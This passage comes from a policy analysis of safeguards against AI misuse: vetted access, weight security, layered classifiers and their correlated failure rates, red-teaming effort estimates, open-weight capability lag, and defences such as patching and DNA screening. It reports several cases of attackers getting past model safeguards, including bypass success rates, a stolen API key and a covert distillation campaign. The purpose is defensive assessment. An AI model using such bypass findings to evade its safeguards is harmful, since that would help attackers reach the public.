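This is the strongest way to restrict a model while keeping it useful to specialists, and it was the only kind of access that met the $1 billion limit in Anterola and colleagues' rough calculation.

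Vetting has two weaknesses. A trusted person can become an attacker. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and he would probably have passed any check of his credentials. Criminals can also take over a trusted customer's account. In one case from Anthropic's September report, attackers stole a company's AI access key, a code that lets its software use the model, and used it for about three weeks. An identity check at sign-up doesn't prevent this, so AI companies need to keep monitoring the accounts they have approved.

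Honest users without a well-known employer may struggle to qualify for access. A student in Lagos or a volunteer who maintains a small software project can have as good a reason to use the model as an employee of a large security company. AI companies could accept references from universities or professional bodies, but someone has to check those too.

### Protecting the weights

If thieves copy the weights, they can run the model without classifiers, monitoring or identity checks, and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Companies therefore limit which employees can reach the weights, require more than one person to approve a transfer, and watch for unusual activity. They can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that store the weights. Copying a one-terabyte model at one megabyte per second would take nearly 12 days, so the security team would have time to notice.

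The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels, from SL 1 to SL 5. Roughly, SL 2 should withstand competent individual hackers, SL 3 organised criminals and dishonest employees, and SL 4 most operations by capable states. Google's safety framework refers to SL 2, SL 3 and SL 4 but doesn't specify the measures needed to reach them, because the company expects those measures to change. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, points out this omission. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but an outside inspector would still need to see the details.

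Strong protection for a model's weights takes a long time to put in place because it can require new buildings, hardware and working habits. It also can't prevent every form of copying. In the only misuse case in Anthropic's September report that involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, the culprits ran an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to copy a model's abilities into another model. They needed access to the service rather than the weights, so the defense against such campaigns is account monitoring.

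### What several layers add

Developers combine safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025 update) concludes that combining measures from training, deployment and later monitoring strengthens protection. The benefit is smaller if the measures fail on the same requests.

Suppose a service has three layers, and each lets through 10% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

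0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001

or one request in 1,000. Now suppose the developer trained all three on similar examples, so that they share a blind spot covering 5% of dangerous requests. Each layer still lets through 10% overall, and the other failures remain independent. Outside the blind spot, each layer must then let through about 5.3% of requests, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10. The share that gets past all three becomes

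0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.050

or 50 requests in 1,000. The service is 50 times less secure than the first calculation suggests, although each layer looks exactly as good as before when tested alone. Adding a fourth layer with the same blind spot would hardly help.

The combined failure rate of several layers is the first layer's failure rate multiplied by the second layer's failure rate *on requests that got past the first*, and so on. Testers therefore have to test the layers together.

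Safeguards are more likely to fail independently when they rely on different information. Two classifiers given the same text may make the same mistake, while an identity check relies on facts about the person. A classifier and an identity check can still fail together, since a real scientist with bad intentions could pass the identity check and ask questions that look like normal research.

Monitoring also helps by limiting how many times an attacker can try. The November 2025 update found that attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 6.7% chance of success. On that assumption, an attacker whose account the company suspended after three attempts would succeed only about 19% of the time. The attacker could open another account, so suspensions work much better alongside identity checks.

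### How strong the evidence is

Companies test safeguards by *red-teaming*, in which people or software try to get prohibited help from the model. A success rate alone is hard to interpret, because a determined attacker may try for weeks while a casual one gives up after ten minutes. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes estimating the effort needed to evade the safeguards and putting that estimate into a model of uplift.

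Suppose 1,000 people a year would misuse a model if it had no safeguards, and a red team finds that with safeguards, it takes 100 hours to get the help those people want. If only 5% of them would persist that long, 50 would succeed. But if a way around the safeguards becomes widely known and the effort falls to one hour, perhaps 600 would succeed. The company has to keep updating its estimate after release and have a plan for a sudden drop in the effort required.

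Developers can measure red-team effort in a test, but they mostly have to guess how persistent attackers would be, because people who want to commit a massacre can't be surveyed about how much time they would spend on it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers and outside researchers have only begun to explore structured ways of turning safeguard tests into estimates of the remaining risk.

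*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence. In the study, 527 people without expert knowledge wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 67 experts assessed them. The developer then trained the model against the weaknesses the study had found and updated its content filter. In follow-up tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds set in advance. But the developer had prepared the model for the kinds of help the tests measured, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle other kinds of dangerous requests.

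Outside testers have found weaknesses too. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had obtained information useful for planning attacks from all four leading chatbots they tested. There were too few trials to compare the companies, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). OpenAI later reran requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses with GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or gave safer answers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The government's report includes no independent check of that result, which also doesn't show how many harmless requests the newer model refuses.

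Some testers work with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse, with findings exchanged quickly so that the company could fix problems as they came up. Such tests can go deeper than tests done without the developer's help, but the public usually learns about them from the company. Bengio and colleagues found that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, which makes the safeguards hard to compare independently.

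The real-world record is also hard to interpret. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos-class models. Effective safeguards would produce this result, but Fable 5 had been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended, while the older models had been available throughout. Attackers may also have preferred the older models because their safeguards were weaker, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

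The evidence supports the modest claim that safeguards stop many casual attempts at misuse and make the rest slower and more likely to attract attention. It doesn't support a figure such as "99% of biological misuse prevented", and a planner should be suspicious of any policy that depends on such a figure.

### Matching measures to thresholds

A company can suspend an account in minutes and tighten an existing classifier in days, but only if it has already built the tools and hired people to run them. It should start building and hiring at the alert threshold.

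| Level | Begin preparing | Switch on within days |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | Filtered data for the next model, precise classifiers, a vetting process, stronger weight security | More frequent tests, closer monitoring of accounts |
| The model may substantially help novices | Protection of the weights against states | Classifiers for the dangerous field, faster suspension of suspicious accounts |
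| The model may substantially help experts, or attack well-defended targets without help | Independent tests of all the layers together | A broad block for the public, with full abilities only for vetted users |

The weights should be safe from organised criminals by the second level and from most states by the third. A developer that hasn't reached the required standard can delay the release or, in the worst case, stop running the model, because a data centre can't be secured in a few days.

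Crude safeguards are usually quicker to introduce than precise ones. A company only needs to recognise biology to block nearly all biology questions, but it needs expert examples, repeated tests and a process for correcting mistakes to block weapons work while allowing vaccine research. Suppose a complete block costs legitimate users $5 million a week and a precise classifier takes 20 weeks to build. If the company waits until the capability threshold to start building the classifier and uses the block in the meantime, it will impose $100 million in unnecessary costs, even if the block keeps everyone safe. It can avoid most of those costs by starting at the alert threshold.

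Work on safeguards can be hurried. In the month before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. A large company can do that for one release, but a small developer may not have other staff to move.

The way a model is released has to match the safeguards that are ready. A model that needs classifiers and vetting to stay below a risk threshold can't be released safely with open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that open-weight models largely lack the safeguards that companies apply during deployment. Before publishing the weights, the developer would have to show that filtering the training data is enough by itself to keep the risk below the threshold, even if a capable attacker trains the model further. If the developer can't show this,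 it should keep the weights private, although this only delays the danger if another developer later publishes a comparable model.

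## Preparing defences before a capability spreads

One company's safeguards stop protecting people once criminals can get the same ability from a model without safeguards. Society then depends on defences that work whatever model the attacker uses, such as software updates, checks on orders of genetic material, and bank checks on who is receiving a payment. Many of these defences take longer to build than an AI capability takes to spread.

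### How a capability spreads

Rival developers usually get there first. Within a few months of Mythos Preview's first success on The Last Ones in April 2026, four closed models on public release had completed the range too, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is the former name of CAISSI, the American testing centre.)

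Open-weight models follow the most advanced ones, and the cost of any given ability keeps falling. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) add in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that by then 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A regulator trying to control every model above a fixed level of ability would have to watch more organisations each year.

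Running a model also gets cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model 71 times for the price of one Opus run. But it got less far through The Last Ones than the Claude models did, and extra attempts help little if a model always gets stuck at the same step.

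Theft is the fastest route because the thief doesn't have to develop the capability. Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after the company offered it to researchers on request. A developer can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this to Anthropic. The accusation is unproven, and Moonshot's own research may explain its progress.

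### The measured delay

To measure the delay, AISI matched each open-weight model with the closed model that performed most like it and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed like Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it performed like Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because the comparison covers only a few ranges. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the true delay may be slightly shorter.

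Other estimates are similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's cyber skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6, but its general abilities closer to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The Decoder reports one by Lyptus Research, which tested models on 291 tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the newest cyber estimate, for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026.

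| Source | Open-weight models | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| Lyptus Research | Several | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
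| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The delay also depends on which achievement the tester chooses. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's new open-weight model. On average it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. When asked to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, it did not run its own code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models succeeded in 20 on average.

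Kimi K3 was still well behind by those measures, but it completed the whole range in one of its ten runs, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A criminal who can make many attempts needs only one success, so for him the delay was already over. The averages are more useful to a company that wants to know when attacks will become routine.

*How far behind are open models?* points out a bias that may make delays look too long. The first model to cross a threshold has often done so partly by luck, and closed models get more chances at this because testers run them more often. The post also distinguishes measuring a past delay from predicting a future one. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, but nobody could have known that when o1-preview came out, and planners always face the same uncertainty about the newest model.

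### Why the next delay may be different

AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. If open-weight developers stayed four to seven months behind the trend, they would need 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, which means between March and June 2027. A shortage of advanced chips could hold them back further, as Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argued about Chinese developers in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

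Developers can also catch up faster by concentrating on one skill. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, having it practise in controlled environments. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had arrived. On that view, the delay after Mythos Preview was about five months.

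Barry's figure suggests a longer one. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release is January or February 2026, so GLM-5.3 had apparently not yet reached Mythos Preview's level on Epoch's index. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and favours restricted release, but they tested the model directly. Both findings can be right if GLM-5.3 builds the same kinds of attack as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often.

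A comparison of release dates also leaves out any later gains from better tools or larger budgets. In the Lyptus study, the time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when its budget was increased from two million tokens to ten million. If open models gain as much, a new tool or a fall in prices could spread a capability without any new model.

### The adaptation buffer

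In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

If a defence takes *L* months to build and the buffer lasts *B* months, work must begin *L* − *B* months before the capability first appears. With a buffer of four to seven months, a nine-month defence therefore has to be started two to five months before then. If the result is negative, work can start after the capability appears. The preparation times below are rough estimates, except the one for the bank check, which comes from an EU law.

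| Defence | Preparation | Latest start, 7-month buffer | Latest start, 4-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a finished security update | 1 month | 6 months after the capability appears | 3 months after |
| Round-the-clock security monitoring at a hospital | 9 months | 2 months before | 5 months before |
| A check of payees' names at every bank | 19 months | 12 months before | 15 months before |
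| Replacing a hospital's old computer systems | 36 months | 29 months before | 32 months before |

A planner who knew the buffer exactly would still need a forecast for every row but the first. In the invented forecast for 40-hour cyber tasks, there was a 10% chance that a model would reach that level by November 2027 and a 56% chance by June 2028. With a four-month buffer, a planner who counts from June 2028 can start her nine-month defence in January 2028. If she wants a 90% chance of being ready in time, she has to count from November 2027 and start in June 2027.

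She could use an alert threshold instead of a date. A threshold of about 17 hours would give her the five months' notice she needs if capability doubles every four months.

Defenders who hear about a capability late have less time to prepare before it spreads. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, but AISI didn't publish its Zero Energy results until 1 December. If open-weight models match Astra four to seven months after the designation, they will do so between January and April 2027. A company that first took notice in December would have one to four months left to prepare.

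Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can postpone open release, or testers can forecast a dangerous capability sooner. She considers uplift trials valuable because they can help testers make those earlier forecasts.

### Fixing software and replacing old systems

Bernardi and colleagues sort defences by the point at which they interrupt the harm. For an attack on a hospital's patient records, *avoidance* makes criminals less likely to try, for example because the police catch more of them. *Defence* makes the attempt fail, for example because the hospital has already repaired the flaw. A *remedy* limits the damage afterwards, through measures such as backups the attackers can't reach and a way to treat patients using paper records for a week. Remedies deserve more attention than they get because they work even against an attack nobody foresaw.

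Repairing a flaw takes longer than finding one. The software's developers have to write an update, or patch, and test that it doesn't break anything else. Each organisation that uses the software then has to test the patch again and find a time to switch its machines off to install it. As an example of what this testing is meant to prevent, *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports around the world in 2024.

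Hospitals, water companies and ports are in the worst position. Many run old systems that nobody updates, and they can't pay what banks pay for security staff. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that these organisations have survived partly because skilled human attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap AI attacks would end that protection. Higher pay wouldn't help quickly, since training new specialists can take years.

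After the Zero Energy results, Britain's NCSC advised organisations to take legacy systems offline, Engadget reports. The agency's Peter Haigh said that only the urgency of its advice was new. Disconnecting an old machine is much quicker than replacing it, but a hospital can't easily disconnect one that runs its scanner.

Governments can shorten these times with funding. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, and one team is building simulated hospitals to test them. Ee and Kraprayoon want similar programmes for water, ports and electricity. They would start with the services whose loss would harm people soonest and with software that many sectors share, and would send engineers to organisations that can't install the tools themselves.

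### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer. Anthropic launched it in April 2026, giving Mythos Preview to about 50 technology companies and other partners so that they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model.

After a month, Anthropic said its partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox.

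Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Repairs to these projects have been slow. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) analyse the company's public ledger as of 2 November.

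| Findings in Anthropic's ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 37,966 |
| Made public | 7,349 |
| Of these: duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. At that rate, maintainers would need about 49 years to fix the flaws already reported to them.

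The ledger understates real progress because it leaves out many repairs. Mozilla's 271 repairs alone exceed the ledger's total. Anthropic updates it only occasionally, and VulnCheck has counted 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to the company, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. The partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own code by July, but outsiders can't see most of that code, so they can't tell what share of those flaws the partners have repaired.

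The work is delayed at two steps, first when someone has to confirm that a finding is real and then when a maintainer has to fix it. In October, Anthropic said its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* mentions reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

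Anthropic responded with a scanner that maintainers can request for their own projects. This reduces the work for the company's reviewers but leaves volunteer maintainers to check the findings. Of 34 published reports about curl, which many programs use to transfer data, the maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity. The other nine had not yet been assessed.

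VulnCheck doubts that the flaws were ever very dangerous, since attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442. The company sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in how people judge rival sources. A successful head start would also explain the low number, because attackers had no comparable model for most of that time and some of the flaws were fixed before attackers could use them.

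The duplicates are more worrying. The ledger listed two in September and well over 1,600 in November, so other people are finding the same flaws independently. Attackers with a similar model could do that too, and they might find any confirmed flaw that hasn't been repaired yet.

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, which created a short adaptation buffer. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, so attackers may now have a model they can use. Glasswing's partners therefore had a head start of about five months, and the maintainers of many open-source projects spent much of that time waiting for vulnerability reports or sorting through them.

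Other companies have noticed the bottleneck. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery* describes new tools and partnerships meant to get patches deployed, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits. These credits pay for model use, but a water company also needs staff who can supervise the model and know which pump must never stop. Ee and Kraprayoon regard such staff as the scarcer resource.

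### Defences against biological attacks

A company that makes synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This works whichever AI model an attacker uses, provided that he needs to buy the DNA. He may look for a supplier that doesn't screen, or split his order between several, so screening protects much better when all suppliers have to do it and can compare suspicious orders.

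The evidence that screening would help is mostly expert opinion. Biosecurity experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that compulsory screening, combined with stronger safeguards on models, would remove most of the risk that AI adds. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order on AI included screening rules, as Toner notes, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. A law would be harder to reverse but would take longer to pass.

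Disease surveillance shortens the time between the first infections and the response. If cases double every five days, health officials who detect an outbreak 20 days earlier face one sixteenth as many cases. Stockpiled masks can then protect nurses and other essential workers immediately, whatever the pathogen is. Governments have to buy the masks years in advance and replace them when they expire, so the funding is easy to cut after a decade without a major outbreak.

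Vaccines are slower. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first thoroughly tested vaccine about 11 months later. Manufacturing and distributing the doses took longer still. Toner suggests preparing before an outbreak by developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses and building factories that can switch products quickly. She offers this as a sketch, since she isn't a biosecurity specialist.

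COVID-19 also shows how a country can waste a buffer. China kept the virus out for about two years, but it vaccinated too few of its vulnerable old people and used vaccines weaker than the best foreign ones. Ee and Kraprayoon note that a wave of deaths followed when China ended its controls.

### Payment and identity checks

Most of the time to prepare defences against AI-assisted fraud has already gone, because scammers don't need a frontier model to write a convincing message. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, similarly says in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* that mid-tier systems already give cybercriminals a meaningful advantage.

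Banks can still interrupt the fraud at the payment. Before a transfer, the bank can check whether the recipient's name matches the account and warn the customer if it doesn't. In March 2024 the EU adopted a law requiring this check, and banks in the euro area had 19 months, until October 2025, to offer it. The check helps against a swindler who poses as a builder and sends a false invoice, but it does little for a woman who believes she is in love with the account holder, because the name she has may match the account. Holding the first payment to a new recipient for a day gives her family or her bank time to intervene.

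Banks also need a reason to spend money on such measures. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, so preventing fraud now saves them money.

Checks that use a separate channel last longer than checks that rely on recognising a voice or a face, which get weaker as AI imitates people better. If a man gets a call that sounds like his daughter asking for money, he can check by hanging up and ringing the number he has always used for her, however good the imitation is.

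### Restricting access or building resilience

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other criminals for as long as possible. In Toner's summary, they would do this by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts the premises they start from: some people will try to use AI for catastrophic attacks, society can't reliably stop them at present, and one successful attack could kill thousands or millions.

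Toner rejects the conclusion because the cost of achieving a given AI capability keeps falling. She compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large enough plot of land. In AI, something that needed a world-class computing cluster often runs on a good gaming computer only a couple of years later. A permanent ban would therefore become both more intrusive and less effective. She supports limited delays, such as keeping the newest models private for some months, if defenders use the time.

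Others put resilience first. They expect restrictions to delay the spread of capabilities by a few months at most, since the main training methods are widely known. American companies already hide their models' reasoning to make distillation harder, and Anthropic bars Chinese customers, yet the measured delay has become shorter, though it might have shrunk even more without those measures. They think defenders should get broad access to strong models now. OpenAI similarly opposes limiting such models to a few approved partners, although it also earns money from wider access. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai uses the argument to defend open release, saying that small security teams and open-source developers need these tools too.

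A society is exposed to misuse of an AI capability from the day the capability spreads until defences against it are ready. Delaying the spread by a month shortens that exposure by a month, and so does finishing the defences a month sooner, so a government should choose whichever has fewer drawbacks. But delay only helps if people keep building the defences in the meantime. Otherwise the exposure starts later and lasts just as long.

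In cybersecurity, the case for resilience is stronger than the case for restricting access. Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and a repaired flaw stays repaired for everyone who installs the patch. Restrictions also exclude many people who need help. Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American firms, and when the US government blocked foreign access to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes the opportunity this gave an open-weight rival. A short delay is still worthwhile after a jump as large as Astra's, but its value depends on how many hospitals and open-source projects repair their systems before it ends. Glasswing's results suggest that another thousand people to check and install patches would do more good than finding another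 thousand flaws.

The case for restriction is strongest in biology. Protecting people from a new pathogen takes longer than patching software, because vaccines and treatments need months of clinical trials and manufacturing even with better AI models. A single failure could also be irreversible. Withholding detailed help with pathogens from the public for several extra years would therefore be worth considerable inconvenience to scientists, especially if vetted researchers keep their access.

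It is less clear that anyone can achieve such a delay. AISI's figures cover only cyber abilities, and AISI warns against applying them to others. Toner argued that models would soon be able to help novices make known pathogens, and that the buffer for that ability had therefore begun. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability. If open-weight models followed at roughly their usual pace, they reached a similar level by early 2026.

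New restrictions on closed models come too late for that ability, though they may still delay help with more advanced weapons. The materials are easier to control, because an attacker can download a model at home but still has to obtain DNA, equipment and somewhere to work. Compulsory screening of DNA orders also restricts access, and it would keep working after the models had spread. A government that can afford only one biological defence this year should probably start with screening.

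## Comparing policies at several speeds of progress

A government that has listed its possible safeguards and defences must decide which to introduce now and which to keep in reserve. The best choice depends on how fast AI improves, which experts disagree about. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under such uncertainty, and these rules sometimes lead to different policies.

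### Three decision rules

Suppose a government is considering three policies against AI-assisted cyberattacks. It could wait for a serious incident and respond then. It could adopt a staged policy, preparing safeguards now and switching them on when models reach an agreed trigger. Or it could restrict all advanced models now. The table shows invented figures for the total cost of each policy in billions of dollars, counting both the damage from attacks and the burden on honest users.

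| Policy | Slow progress | Trend progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for an incident | 5 | 60 | 200 | 150 |
| Prepare now, act at a trigger | 15 | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| Full restriction now | 50 | 45 | 50 | 45 |

The oldest rule is to choose the policy with the lowest expected cost. The planner multiplies a policy's cost at each speed of progress by the probability of that speed, then adds up the results. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat developed the idea for gambling problems in 1654, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it a modern foundation in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). If slow progress has a probability of 20%, trend progress 50% and fast progress 30%, the expected cost is 91 for waiting, 39 for the staged policy and 47.5 for full restriction.

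But the experts disagree about exactly these probabilities. Suppose they at least agree that slow progress is no longer possible, and call the probability of fast progress *p*. The expected costs are then

staged policy: 30 × (1 − *p*) + 70 × *p* = 30 + 40*p*

full restriction: 45 × (1 − *p*) + 50 × *p* = 45 + 5*p*

The two are equal when *p* is 15/35, or about 43%. Someone who thinks fast progress is 30% likely should choose the staged policy, and someone who thinks it is 50% likely should choose full restriction, even if they agree on every figure in the table.

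A second rule, *minimax regret*, does not require probabilities. Leonard Savage proposed it in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). A policy's regret is the difference between its cost and the cost of the best policy for the speed that actually occurs. If progress is fast, waiting costs 200 and full restriction costs 50, so waiting has a regret of 150. The planner finds each policy's largest regret and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the staged policy, which has a largest regret of 20.

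Minimax regret doesn't require agreement on probabilities, but its result depends on which speeds and policies are in the table. Without the slow column, the largest regret of full restriction falls to 15, and full restriction beats the staged policy. Adding a policy that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose someone proposes shutting down all large data centres, with losses of 100, 80 and 20 from slow to fast progress. The shutdown itself loses because its largest regret is 95. But its loss under fast progress is so low that adding it to the table raises the staged policy's largest regret to 50, and full restriction wins with 45.

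Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described a third approach, *robust decision making*, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners who use it look for a policy that does acceptably well in many possible futures, instead of the best policy for the most likely one. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a forum post, recommends generating thousands of scenarios by computer and combining robust decision making with adaptive planning, in which planners decide in advance how the policy should change as events unfold.

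In the example, the government might accept any cost up to 75. Waiting would then fail under fast progress, while the other two policies would pass at every speed. An analyst would next vary the assumptions behind the staged policy until its cost rose above 75, then try to fix the policy. Someone still has to choose the limit, and with a limit of 60 only full restriction would pass.

### A late trigger

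The staged policy's cost of 70 under fast progress assumes that the safeguards take effect in time. They could be late because the tests understate what a model can do, or because officials spend months arguing about the results. If a delay raises the cost to 120, the staged policy's largest regret becomes 70, and full restriction becomes the best policy by that measure. With the 20%, 50% and 30% probabilities, the staged policy's expected cost rises from 39 to 54, so full restriction also has the lowest expected cost. If slow progress is impossible, full restriction now has a lower expected cost than the staged policy once fast progress is more than about 18% likely, instead of 43%.

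The two policies have the same largest regret when the staged policy's loss under fast progress is 95. If each month of delay adds 10 to that loss, the trigger can be up to two and a half months late before full restriction becomes the better choice. A government that tests models only every three months could use up that margin between two tests.

A staged policy therefore works only as well as its trigger. A minister who chooses it because it looks cheaper than full restriction also has to pay for frequent tests and decide in advance who will act on the results.

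### If-then commitments

One form of staged policy is the *if-then commitment*, in which a developer or government promises to apply a stated safeguard if it observes a stated capability or event. Holden Karnofsky, then at the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, explained the idea in detail in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The commitment applies if a model could advise someone with a college education but no relevant expertise so well that, with perhaps $50,000 and six months, they would have a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't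 do both shouldn't deploy the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* also credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the British government. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended such commitments in the journal *Science*, according to the forum post *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*.

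People who disagree about the pace of progress can support the same promise to add safeguards when models become dangerous. Someone who expects dangerous models next year expects the safeguards next year too, while a sceptic expects to pay for little more than tests. The promise also helps testers know what to look for and lets a company's security staff hire to meet a specific target.

Karnofsky warned from the start that voluntary promises would not, in the long run, stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities. He also thought the method was less suited to harms that build up from many small incidents, which would include most fraud. He hoped companies would try out the commitments and governments would then turn the workable ones into law, perhaps within about two years. That has happened only in part. California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish safety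 frameworks, but Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that no law had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

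The pledge always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the clause to apply when any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

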